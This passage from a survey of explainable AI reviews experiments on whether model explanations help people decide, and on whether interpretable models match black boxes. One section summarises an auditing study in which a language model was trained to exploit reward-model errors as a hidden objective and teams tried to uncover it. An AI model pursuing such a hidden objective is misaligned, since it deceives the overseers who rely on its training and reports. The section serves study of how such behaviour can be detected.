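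### A checklist for papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues respond with a checklist for papers on explainability:

1. **Definition:** Does the paper state precisely what it wants to explain, and to whom?
2. **Falsifiable claims:** Could an experiment show that its main claim is wrong?
3. **Faithfulness:** Does it test the explanation against the model's behaviour in a way that fits its aim?
4. **Application:** Does it describe a concrete use, rather than a vague benefit such as trust?
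5. **Evaluation in context:** Does it test the explanation with the intended users in a real setting, or use a substitute that researchers have validated?

Counterfactual explanations have a precise aim, which is to find the smallest feasible change that alters the decision. The aim is unclear in papers on extracting "human-understandable concepts" from a model that don't define what a concept is.

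A clear aim would help the bank's analyst choose between conflicting methods. It would also require researchers who use autoencoders to state whether they claim to find the model's own features or only a convenient description, though two autoencoders could still find different features.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that foundations could emerge from trial and error, as in deep learning, where working methods came before theory. They reply that deep learning researchers could see predictions improve, whereas explainability has no comparable signal of progress. The lack of such a signal also weakens the checklist. Han and colleagues' experiment showed that the choice of test can determine which method performs best, so a paper could satisfy the third point with a test that favours its own method.

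## Experiments on whether explanations help people

Most of the practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed said that post-hoc methods had helped them. Experiments can test such impressions, but researchers have to specify what kind of help they are measuring. An explanation might help someone predict a model's output, catch its errors, or make more accurate decisions with it. It might also only make people trust the model more.

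These outcomes can move in opposite directions. Suppose the bank's model is right about eight applicants in ten. A loan officer who reviews its decisions catches one of its two errors but overrules two correct decisions, so she gets seven in ten right. If an explanation persuades her to accept all the model's decisions, her accuracy rises to eight in ten and her trust in the model rises too. But she no longer catches any errors, and her review adds nothing to the model's accuracy.

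### A transparent model that people failed to correct

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 1,250 online workers to estimate the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. About 1,000 had help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's weights and others only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment but one, so almost the only difference between the groups with a model was what they saw of it.

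Participants guessed what the model would predict before seeing each prediction. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed best, as advocates of interpretable models would expect. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box. On typical apartments, people would have been more accurate, on average, if they had copied the model.

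The researchers had invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. Participants who could see the weights corrected this overestimate less than participants who couldn't. They also estimated the price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms less accurately, and people who had no model estimated it most accurately. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, gave much the same results.

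These findings count against interpretable models, not post-hoc explanations, because nobody in the experiments used LIME or SHAP. They are also relevant to Rudin's argument that a judge who could see the formula for COMPAS would know what it left out and could adjust for it. People who saw the two-feature model's weights could see that it ignored bedrooms, yet they adjusted less than people who didn't see the weights.

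The weights may have distracted participants. In a third experiment, participants estimated every apartment's price before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than participants who saw the weights in the earlier experiments. In a fourth, some participants read a note saying that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Both remedies are easy to apply, and neither requires a transparent model.

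People who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output, worse even than people who saw none. This analysis was not planned in advance, but the result supports Lipton's point that a linear model with enough inputs can be hard to follow.

In the first experiment, participants also reported slightly more confidence in the transparent two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. Asking people how much they trust a model is therefore a poor substitute for observing how they use it.

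### Explanations and wrong advice

Earlier experiments often found that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in these studies the model alone was more accurate than people using it with explanations. In one study of fake reviews, people were 51.1% accurate alone and 74.6% accurate with an explained model, while the model alone was 87.0% accurate. When the model is more accurate alone, anything that makes people defer to it will raise their accuracy, even if they have understood nothing.

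Bansal and colleagues used models that were about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks, with about 100 people in each group after screening. In the first task, workers decided whether beer reviews were positive, and in the second they did the same for book reviews. In the third, they answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The models got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right.

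One group worked alone, another saw the model's recommendation and confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words or passages that LIME or one of the researchers selected. For LSAT questions, it was a short written argument based on a test-preparation book.

On beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, which was also better than the model alone. When LIME's highlights for the recommended answer were added, people scored 88%. In all three tasks, people who also saw explanations did not score significantly higher than people who saw only the recommendation and confidence.

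For beer reviews and LSAT questions, this was partly because the benefits and harms cancelled out. Explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, explaining the answer improved accuracy by about 5% even when the model was wrong. Most people could spot the model's mistakes on those reviews without help, so participants may have learned to be wary of the model.

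Passages highlighted by a researcher instead of LIME didn't lead to significantly better decisions, which suggests that the problem wasn't just LIME choosing poor highlights. People did like the researcher's highlights more. On beer reviews, 70% of the participants who saw them found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with these low-confidence recommendations less often, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. A person who doubts a recommendation still has to work out the right answer.

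### Clinicians given a biased model

Online workers may be the wrong test subjects for an explanation meant for doctors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

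Each clinician saw two cases without a model's predictions, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. One biased model, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

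Without a model, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points:

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model and heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model and heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, the heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible. Even a gain of 7.2 points would not have offset the 11.3-point drop in accuracy that the biased model caused.

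The heat maps for the age-based model correctly showed that it was responding to bones, so unfaithful heat maps can't explain this failure, at least for that model. But a clinician also had to notice this, realise that bones reveal a patient's age, and conclude that the model was detecting old age rather than pneumonia. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of the participants didn't know that models could be systematically biased, so many of them had no reason to look for bias.

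The result also differs from that of Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations could make people worse at dealing with wrong advice. The heat maps gave the clinicians little protection, but they didn't make the clinicians' losses any larger.

Other medical studies are more favourable, but often because they measured something else, such as trust. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight compared counterfactual images with LIME and another attribution method in 118 participants without medical expertise. Counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Another of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated GradCAM's heat maps highly for understandability and trust. Such ratings can't show whether the heat maps would help clinicians diagnose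 more patients correctly.

A third study from the review did measure diagnosis. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without a model, then with a model's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Because the maps came last, any benefit from practice would have raised the accuracy measured with them.

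*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions, but its participants received only correct advice. An explanation that made people accept any advice, right or wrong, would also have improved accuracy in this experiment.

### A hundred experiments combined

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they expressed each result as a standardised difference, roughly

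$$g=\frac{\text{average score of people with AI}-\text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}.$$

On the outcomes the researchers measured, people working with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect size ($g$) of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever did better alone in that experiment, the people or the AI, with an average $g$ of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

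Neither showing participants an explanation nor showing them the AI's confidence made a significant difference. Whether people were better than the AI on their own mattered much more. When they were, people and the AI together outperformed either alone ($g=0.46$), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g=-0.54$).

In one team's experiments, the AI was 73% accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying photographs of birds. People were 55% accurate on the reviews alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Explanations are supposed to give that ability to people who lack it, but the combined results show little sign that they do.

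This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may appear. The experiments differed in their tasks, participants and models, and about 98% of the variation in the results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. Averaging the results could easily hide the effect of a useful kind of explanation among several useless ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on factors such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to check.

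*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the meta-analysis, argues that researchers have neglected how people learn to work with AI, and that people who can't learn won't adapt how they use its advice. Learning may well matter, but some experiments gave participants a chance to learn. Bansal and colleagues told participants after each of 50 reviews whether they were right, and explanations still brought no significant improvement.

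### Explanations written by language models

The meta-analysis covers studies only up to mid-2023, so it leaves out most experiments on explanations written by language models. The explanations in these experiments usually argue that an answer is correct, so the experiments test how people respond to plausible text, whether or not it faithfully describes how the model reached the answer.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each question correctly. Participants saw an answer from a fictional language model, which was correct half the time. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both. The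 researchers had ChatGPT justify the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used harder material. High-school graduates judged answers by the language model DeepSeek-R1 to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones in one of five formats, with 25 people per format. The table shows how often people accepted the answers in both experiments.

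| Experiment | What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
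| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study accepted more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. They seemed unable to tell good explanations from bad ones. On a seven-point scale, they rated the justification at 5.52 on average when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. They were also much less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question when they saw an explanation (for right answers, 28% with an explanation and 71% without).

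Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by less than 5. Because half of the answers were right, average accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.7%. People who believe explanations more readily may therefore make better decisions on average, particularly if the model is usually right, but be more likely to be misled when it is wrong. Sources alone did better for both right and wrong answers and raised average accuracy to 52.6%, even though people clicked on them only about 28% of the time.

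Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. This suggests explanations can help people catch errors if the errors are visible in the text. But the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions may have contributed.

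Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this only for one-sided explanations, which raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. Each format had about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference is roughly four judgments. The full reasoning barely changed acceptance of wrong answers and raised acceptance of right ones by almost 15 percentage points, which looks more like a benefit than a harm.

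Giving arguments on both sides worked best against errors. With either this format or the summary, people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the answer alone, though the summary's margins were smaller. Palod and colleagues mistakenly write that only the two-sided format achieved both improvements. The groups were so small that the ranking of the formats could easily change in another experiment.

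Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI, DeepSeek-R1, had reached its answer. Participants said yes to 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of R1's full reasoning, even though a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered. Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw a single explanation trusted it as much when it was unfaithful as when it was genuine.

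### When written explanations reduced errors

Written explanations have also helped people catch mistakes. In an experiment with LSAT questions, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared a language model's explanations with three alternatives. In the table, "recovery" means a person reached the right answer after the AI recommended a wrong one.

| What people saw | Agreed with right recommendations | Recovered from wrong ones |
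|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Recommendation with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Agreement and recovery both rose considerably with the language model's explanations. If the explanations had only made people more compliant, recovery should have fallen, so the result can't be a side effect of deference. That makes it the clearest favourable result among these experiments, although people still failed to correct more than half of the wrong recommendations.

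One possible reason is that readers can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants could not check the population of Brazil without following a link. This can't be the whole reason, because Bansal and colleagues also used written arguments for LSAT questions, and those arguments made people less accurate when the recommendation was wrong.

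*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* provides further evidence that it helps to let people check. Participants judged a model's verdicts on factual claims and could easily open the two passages of evidence for each claim. Sixty-four percent opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations.

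Fluent text can therefore produce the over-reliance that Bansal and colleagues found with highlighted words, but it doesn't always. The risk is greatest when readers have nothing else to go on and the text gives reasons for only one answer. A loan applicant who receives only a well-written refusal letter from her bank is in this position.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In all of these experiments, people judged one output at a time. Developers more often want to know whether something is wrong with a model in general. In earlier tests on image models with planted signals, explanations didn't help users who didn't know what to look for. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an exercise with a more encouraging outcome.

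In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives", researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model for worrying behaviour and its causes, without knowing how it was trained. Three of the teams discovered the hidden objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

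The experiment is good evidence that skilled people can find a planted objective with a combination of tools, but much weaker evidence about what the autoencoders added. The three successful teams had access to the model's internal parameters and its training data, while the unsuccessful team could only send the model prompts and read its answers. The unsuccessful team therefore lacked both the data and the autoencoders, and either could have made the difference. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give several teams the same data and let only some of them use autoencoders.

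The exercise does show how an imperfect explanation can still be useful. An auditor who sees that a feature with a suspicious label is active can use the label to decide what to search for in the training data, even if she doesn't believe it, and then test her suspicion by prompting the model. The clinicians had no comparable way to follow up on a strange heat map.

### The limits of laboratory tasks

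Random assignment is the main strength of most of these experiments. If two groups see the same cases and predictions, and only one sees explanations, a consistent difference between the groups is probably due to the explanations. Researchers can also control how often the model is wrong, which a hospital can't do with real patients.

That control also makes the tasks less realistic. Half of the answers were wrong in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues. Someone using a model that is right 99% of the time may stop checking it, or may notice its mistakes because they are rare. Experiments with frequent errors can't show which is more likely.

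Results from lay participants apply to some users of explanations better than to others. If online workers can't predict a linear model's output from its eight weights, loan applicants will probably struggle too. But the workers in Bansal and colleagues' study spent about 17 seconds on each review, so their results are weak evidence about an analyst who works with the same model for months, as Rudin's team did in New York. Participants' attitudes to AI may also matter. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites evidence that these attitudes are a better predictor than demographics of how well people detect AI errors, and that people with favourable attitudes rely on AI too much.

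None of these experiments compared an explained black box with an interpretable model, which is the comparison that matters most for Rudin's proposal. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came closest, but they showed or hid the weights of linear models and didn't test explanations of a complicated model.

The experiments also didn't include people who were the subject of the decision being explained. An applicant who has been refused a loan wants to know whether the refusal was justified and what she could change, and she has much more at stake than someone paid a few dollars to judge beer reviews. To find out whether explanations help such applicants, researchers could randomly vary what a lender tells real applicants after a refusal, then record how many successfully challenge the decision or later qualify for a loan.

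## Accuracy of interpretable models compared with black boxes

Rudin's stricter rule would ban a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well. Its effect therefore depends on how often such a model exists and whether anyone can find it. Rudin wrote that she had never found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box in her work in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. She also criticised a well-known chart from the US defence research agency DARPA, in which accuracy falls as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units and is not based on data.

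### How to search for a small model

A small model isn't useful if it is small because someone deleted the parts that made it accurate. The usual approach is to look for the model $f$ that minimises its error plus a penalty for size:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\bigl[f(x_i)\neq y_i\bigr]+\lambda\,\mathrm{size}(f).$$

The first term is the fraction of training examples that the model gets wrong. The size might be the number of leaves in a decision tree (the end points where the tree gives an answer). The penalty $\lambda$ is the extra training error an analyst would accept to make the model one unit smaller.

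Suppose $\lambda=0.01$. A tree with 12 leaves and a 20% error rate scores $0.20+0.12=0.32$, and a tree with 4 leaves and a 22% error rate scores $0.22+0.04=0.26$, so the smaller tree has the better (lower) score. If $\lambda$ were 0.001, the scores would be 0.212 and 0.224, and the larger tree would have the better score. The analyst decides how much accuracy is worth giving up for a smaller tree by choosing $\lambda$.

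Finding the best model is hard because the number of possible trees or rule lists is enormous. Older methods such as CART (1984) add one condition at a time, then remove those that don't help. Because they make whichever change looks best at each step, they can miss the best model overall. Rudin complains that they may use 200 conditions where five would do. When such a method does badly, it is also unclear whether no small model fits the data well or the search missed one that does.

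*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) introduced CORELS, an algorithm that avoids this ambiguity for rule lists. In a rule list, the first rule that applies to a person determines their prediction, so later rules can't correct an earlier rule's mistake. Suppose the best list found so far scores 0.26 with $\lambda=0.01$. If another list begins with three rules that misclassify 24% of the people in the data, it will score at least $0.24+0.03=0.27$ however it continues. CORELS can therefore discard every list that begins with those three rules without evaluating any of those lists.

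When nothing is left to examine, the best list found is provably the best one. The proof covers only the training data and lists made from conditions that the analyst supplied. It also takes much longer than finding the list, as these runs on records of police stops in New York show:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Time to prove it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.61 seconds |
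| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6–10 | 56 seconds | about 27 minutes |

The last column is the total running time. Short lists are quick to find, but the search time rises steeply as the penalty falls and longer lists become worthwhile.

Scoring systems, which doctors use widely, present a similar problem. They add up a few whole-number points, such as 1 for each of several risk factors. Fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights can produce a poor scoring system, because three weights of 0.4 would all round to zero, although together they add 1.2 to the score. The RiskSLIM algorithm instead searches directly for the best whole numbers between −10 and 10, with a penalty for each nonzero one. Rudin describes a collaborator who had spent months trying to build such a score by hand.

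### Three rules against COMPAS

The best-known list from CORELS predicts whether someone will face a new charge within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Angelino and colleagues compared lists like this one with COMPAS on the records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida. They divided the records into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. The lists varied slightly between runs and were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS.

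Neither figure is impressive, since about 46% of the people in the data faced a new charge and predicting "no" for everybody would have been right 54% of the time. With about 6,900 people, a true difference of one percentage point in either direction would also be hard to detect, though it would mean 100 more wrong predictions for every 10,000 people.

The comparison with COMPAS is less relevant to the dispute about complexity than it seems. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Angelino and colleagues also converted its 1–10 scores to a yes or no, counting 5 and above as yes. The comparison therefore leaves out any advantage a judge gets from seeing the full score and being able to tell a 5 from a 10.

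Their comparison with eight other algorithms is a better test of whether complexity helps. The eight included random forests, which average the predictions of many trees, and AdaBoost, which adds up many simple models. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy on the Broward data. But they ran the complicated methods with default settings and gave them the same coarse categories as the simpler ones, such as "aged 18–20", so a random forest could not benefit from exact ages. The result shows that a short list did as well as standard methods on these inputs, but more detailed data might still allow better predictions.

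More detail may not help much, however. Given only age and prior offences, CORELS found an even shorter list that did about as well, and it found the same list in all ten runs. Dressel and Farid later got similar accuracy from a logistic regression with the same two features. COMPAS uses more than 130 answers, so most of them seem to add little to its accuracy on this task.

The short lists had the same racial disparities as COMPAS, wrongly predicting new charges for black people more often than for white people. Angelino and colleagues point out that black people in the data were, on average, younger and had more past crimes (4.4 compared with 2.6 for white people). Making a list readable helps people see where the disparity comes from, but doesn't make the list fair.

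On a second task, predicting whether police would find a weapon on someone they had stopped, the methods' results differed more. Logistic regression, AdaBoost and support vector machines found the most weapons but also raised the most false alarms. CORELS found fewer weapons but raised relatively few false alarms. Whether it did as well as the others depends on how one weighs a missed weapon against a needless search.

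### Many good models

One successful list could be luck. Rudin's more general argument is that datasets often permit many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them will probably include a simple one. The statistician Leo Breiman named this multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes in incompatible ways. The Rashomon set contains every model in a class $\mathcal F$ whose error on the data, $\hat L$, is within a margin $\theta$ of the best one's:

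$$\hat R(\mathcal F,\theta)=\Bigl\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \hat L(f)\le\min_{g\in\mathcal F}\hat L(g)+\theta\Bigr\}.$$

If the best model is wrong 20% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class that is wrong at most 21% of the time. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the class that belong to this set.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) makes precise the argument that some simple model is likely to be nearly as good as the best complex one. It starts with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of all models are that good and there are 500 simple models, the chance that none of the simple ones is that good is about $0.99^{500}$, or 0.7%, so at least one almost certainly is.

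In practice, simple models aren't a random sample from a larger class of models, so Semenova and colleagues replace the assumption that they are with two others. They assume that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that a small change to a model causes only a small change in its error. If both hold, a large enough Rashomon set (the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one) contains several simple models. They concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

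The first condition can easily fail. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when an odd number of ten switches are on. Many neural networks with different weights could compute this perfectly, so there would be a huge number of good models if each set of weights counted as a separate model. But these networks all compute the same function, and a decision tree needs $2^{10}=1{,}024$ leaves to compute it, because changing any one switch changes the answer. Rudin's informal version avoids this problem by requiring the good models to make different predictions.

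Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard algorithms on the data. If very different ones perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. This check is useful and takes little effort, but similar scores could also mean that all the algorithms found the same complicated pattern, so an analyst can be sure that an equally accurate simple model exists only by finding one.

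### How noise helps simple models

Many simple models may do well on data about people because the outcomes are partly random. Whether someone commits another crime may depend on whether they find a job, which nobody knows when they leave prison. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how this randomness could lead analysts to simpler models:

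1. Random outcomes make a model's measured error more variable.
2. Models therefore do worse on new data than on the data used to train them.
3. Analysts notice this when they test their models and switch to a simpler class.
4. A larger share of the models in the simpler class are good, so an even simpler one may be among them.

Some arithmetic shows why noise reduces the advantage of a more accurate model. If each yes-or-no label has a probability $\rho$ of being flipped, a model with error rate $e$ will appear to have an error rate of

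$$e(1-\rho)+(1-e)\rho=\rho+(1-2\rho)e.$$

If two models have error rates of 10% and 14%, flipping a fifth of the labels raises those rates to 26% and 28.4%, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. If the margin for the Rashomon set is 3 points, the second model now qualifies. The gap is also harder to measure, because with 1,000 test examples the standard error of the first model's measured error rate rises from about 0.9 to 1.4 points.

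The smaller gap is good news for the simple model only if the noise comes from randomness in the outcomes themselves. Nobody could have predicted that randomness, so the smaller gap is the real one. But if clerks recorded a fifth of the outcomes incorrectly, the simple model is still 4 points worse at predicting what happened, and the recording errors make the gap look smaller than it is. Semenova and colleagues suspect that real datasets contain both kinds of noise, and they cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in such datasets are noisy.

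They tested the argument by flipping up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and counting the nearly optimal decision trees with a depth of up to four. On average, the number of these trees rose with the noise. Even without added noise, the COMPAS records and a set of credit applications from FICO had more of them than cleaner datasets, such as one on evaluating cars. In separate tests, the share of good models fell as they allowed deeper trees or linear models with more terms.

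The noise experiment supports the claim that noisy data have many good models, but all its trees were already fairly simple, so it can't show whether the best of them would match a neural network. The analyst tests that in the third step by comparing simple and complex models on new data, and the complex model could be more accurate. Semenova and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments.

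The pressure towards simple models should also weaken as datasets grow. In their bound on how much worse a model does on new data, the main term is proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ measures the variability of the error and $n$ is the number of examples. A hundred times as much data makes that term about ten times smaller. A bank with millions of past loans could therefore use a much more complex model than a hospital with a few thousand patients, even if its outcomes were just as noisy. The complex model would be more accurate only if the data contained complicated patterns.

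*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) goes further and states that "very sparse models perform similarly to complicated black box models" on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. (Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns, like loan applications.) The evidence on arrests and some credit data fits this claim, but the theory alone can't establish that it holds for most such problems. The claim also doesn't cover tabular problems with nearly certain outcomes, such as identifying a material from its measured properties.

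Having many good models to choose from is a problem for interpretable models too. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents this variety as an opportunity to choose a model that is fair or easy to understand. But it notes that good models can differ dramatically in which features matter most and in what they predict for individuals. Two equally accurate rule lists might refuse a loan applicant for different reasons, or one of them might approve her. Even if she were certain that the bank had stated its rule correctly, she could reasonably ask why it had chosen that rule.

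### Additive models and newer rivals

Rule lists are among the most restrictive interpretable models. Additive models are more flexible, because they give each feature its own curve and add up the results:

$$g(x)=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

The bank could plot the curve for income, read off how many points £30,000 contributes, and do the same for the debt ratio. The optional second sum covers pairs of features that matter in combination. An explainable boosting machine is a model of this kind that builds its curves from many small decision trees. The most accurate alternatives are usually boosted trees, which also add up many trees but let each one combine several features. An additive model with pairs can't represent a pattern that depends on three features at once, such as whether an odd number of three switches are on.

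An early test came in 2018, when FICO held a credit-scoring competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes, and that an additive model won the FICO Recognition Prize. She was on the team that built it, so she wasn't a neutral observer, but it is a good example of an interpretable model succeeding where the organisers hadn't expected one.

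Black boxes for tabular data have also improved since then. In *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2025), Hollmann and colleagues described TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table of examples, it predicts the missing outcomes without further training. On small datasets of up to 10,000 rows, where one might expect simple models to have the best chance, it beat boosted trees that the researchers had spent hours tuning.

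The 2025 benchmark TabArena compares many methods on 51 datasets and ranks explainable boosting machines below the leading boosted trees. But rankings can exaggerate differences. A method that is 0.1 points less accurate on every dataset would lose every comparison, although a bank might gladly accept that difference for a model its staff can read. A ranking averaged over 51 datasets also can't show how large the gap would be on one bank's loans.

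These results make it hard to argue that interpretable models always match the best black boxes on tabular data, but they are consistent with Rudin's weaker claim that interpretable models don't have to be less accurate. Her proposal that organisations report how well interpretable methods do on the same task as a black box is also easier to defend than a general prediction about accuracy, because it would provide the relevant figure for each decision.

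### Prototypes, concepts and image patches

The argument from noise is weaker for photographs, where most labels are clear and the inputs are millions of pixels with no individual meaning. A short rule about single pixels would be useless, so researchers keep most of a neural network and constrain its last steps so that people can follow them.

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. In Rudin's example, a network identifies a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training data. The network multiplies the similarity to each prototype by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for the species. If the similarities were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and each had a weight of 2, the score would be 4.4. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built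 from, and she emphasises that the model actually computes its predictions from these comparisons.

The arithmetic is faithful, but a person who sees two heads side by side will assume that the network finds them similar for the same reasons people do. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this assumption in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021). They made a prototype of a bird's head match a bird's belly by adding noise that people couldn't see. They also showed that compressing a photograph could change its similarity to a prototype, even though it looked almost the same to a person.

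The location of the match can also be misleading. By the last layers of a deep network, the numbers stored for one part of an image can contain information from much of the rest, so the network might highlight a head while responding partly to the branch behind it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) makes this criticism of a prototype network built on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them.

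Jeanneret and colleagues designed the Hindered Transformer, a network that stops patches of an image from exchanging information. A separate summary collects information from every patch at each layer, and the final score for a class is exactly the sum of these contributions. If an image scores 5.0 for "husky", for example, the ears might contribute 3.2, the snout 1.1 and everything else 0.7. They tested the network on six image collections and describe its loss of accuracy as a "reasonable trade-off".

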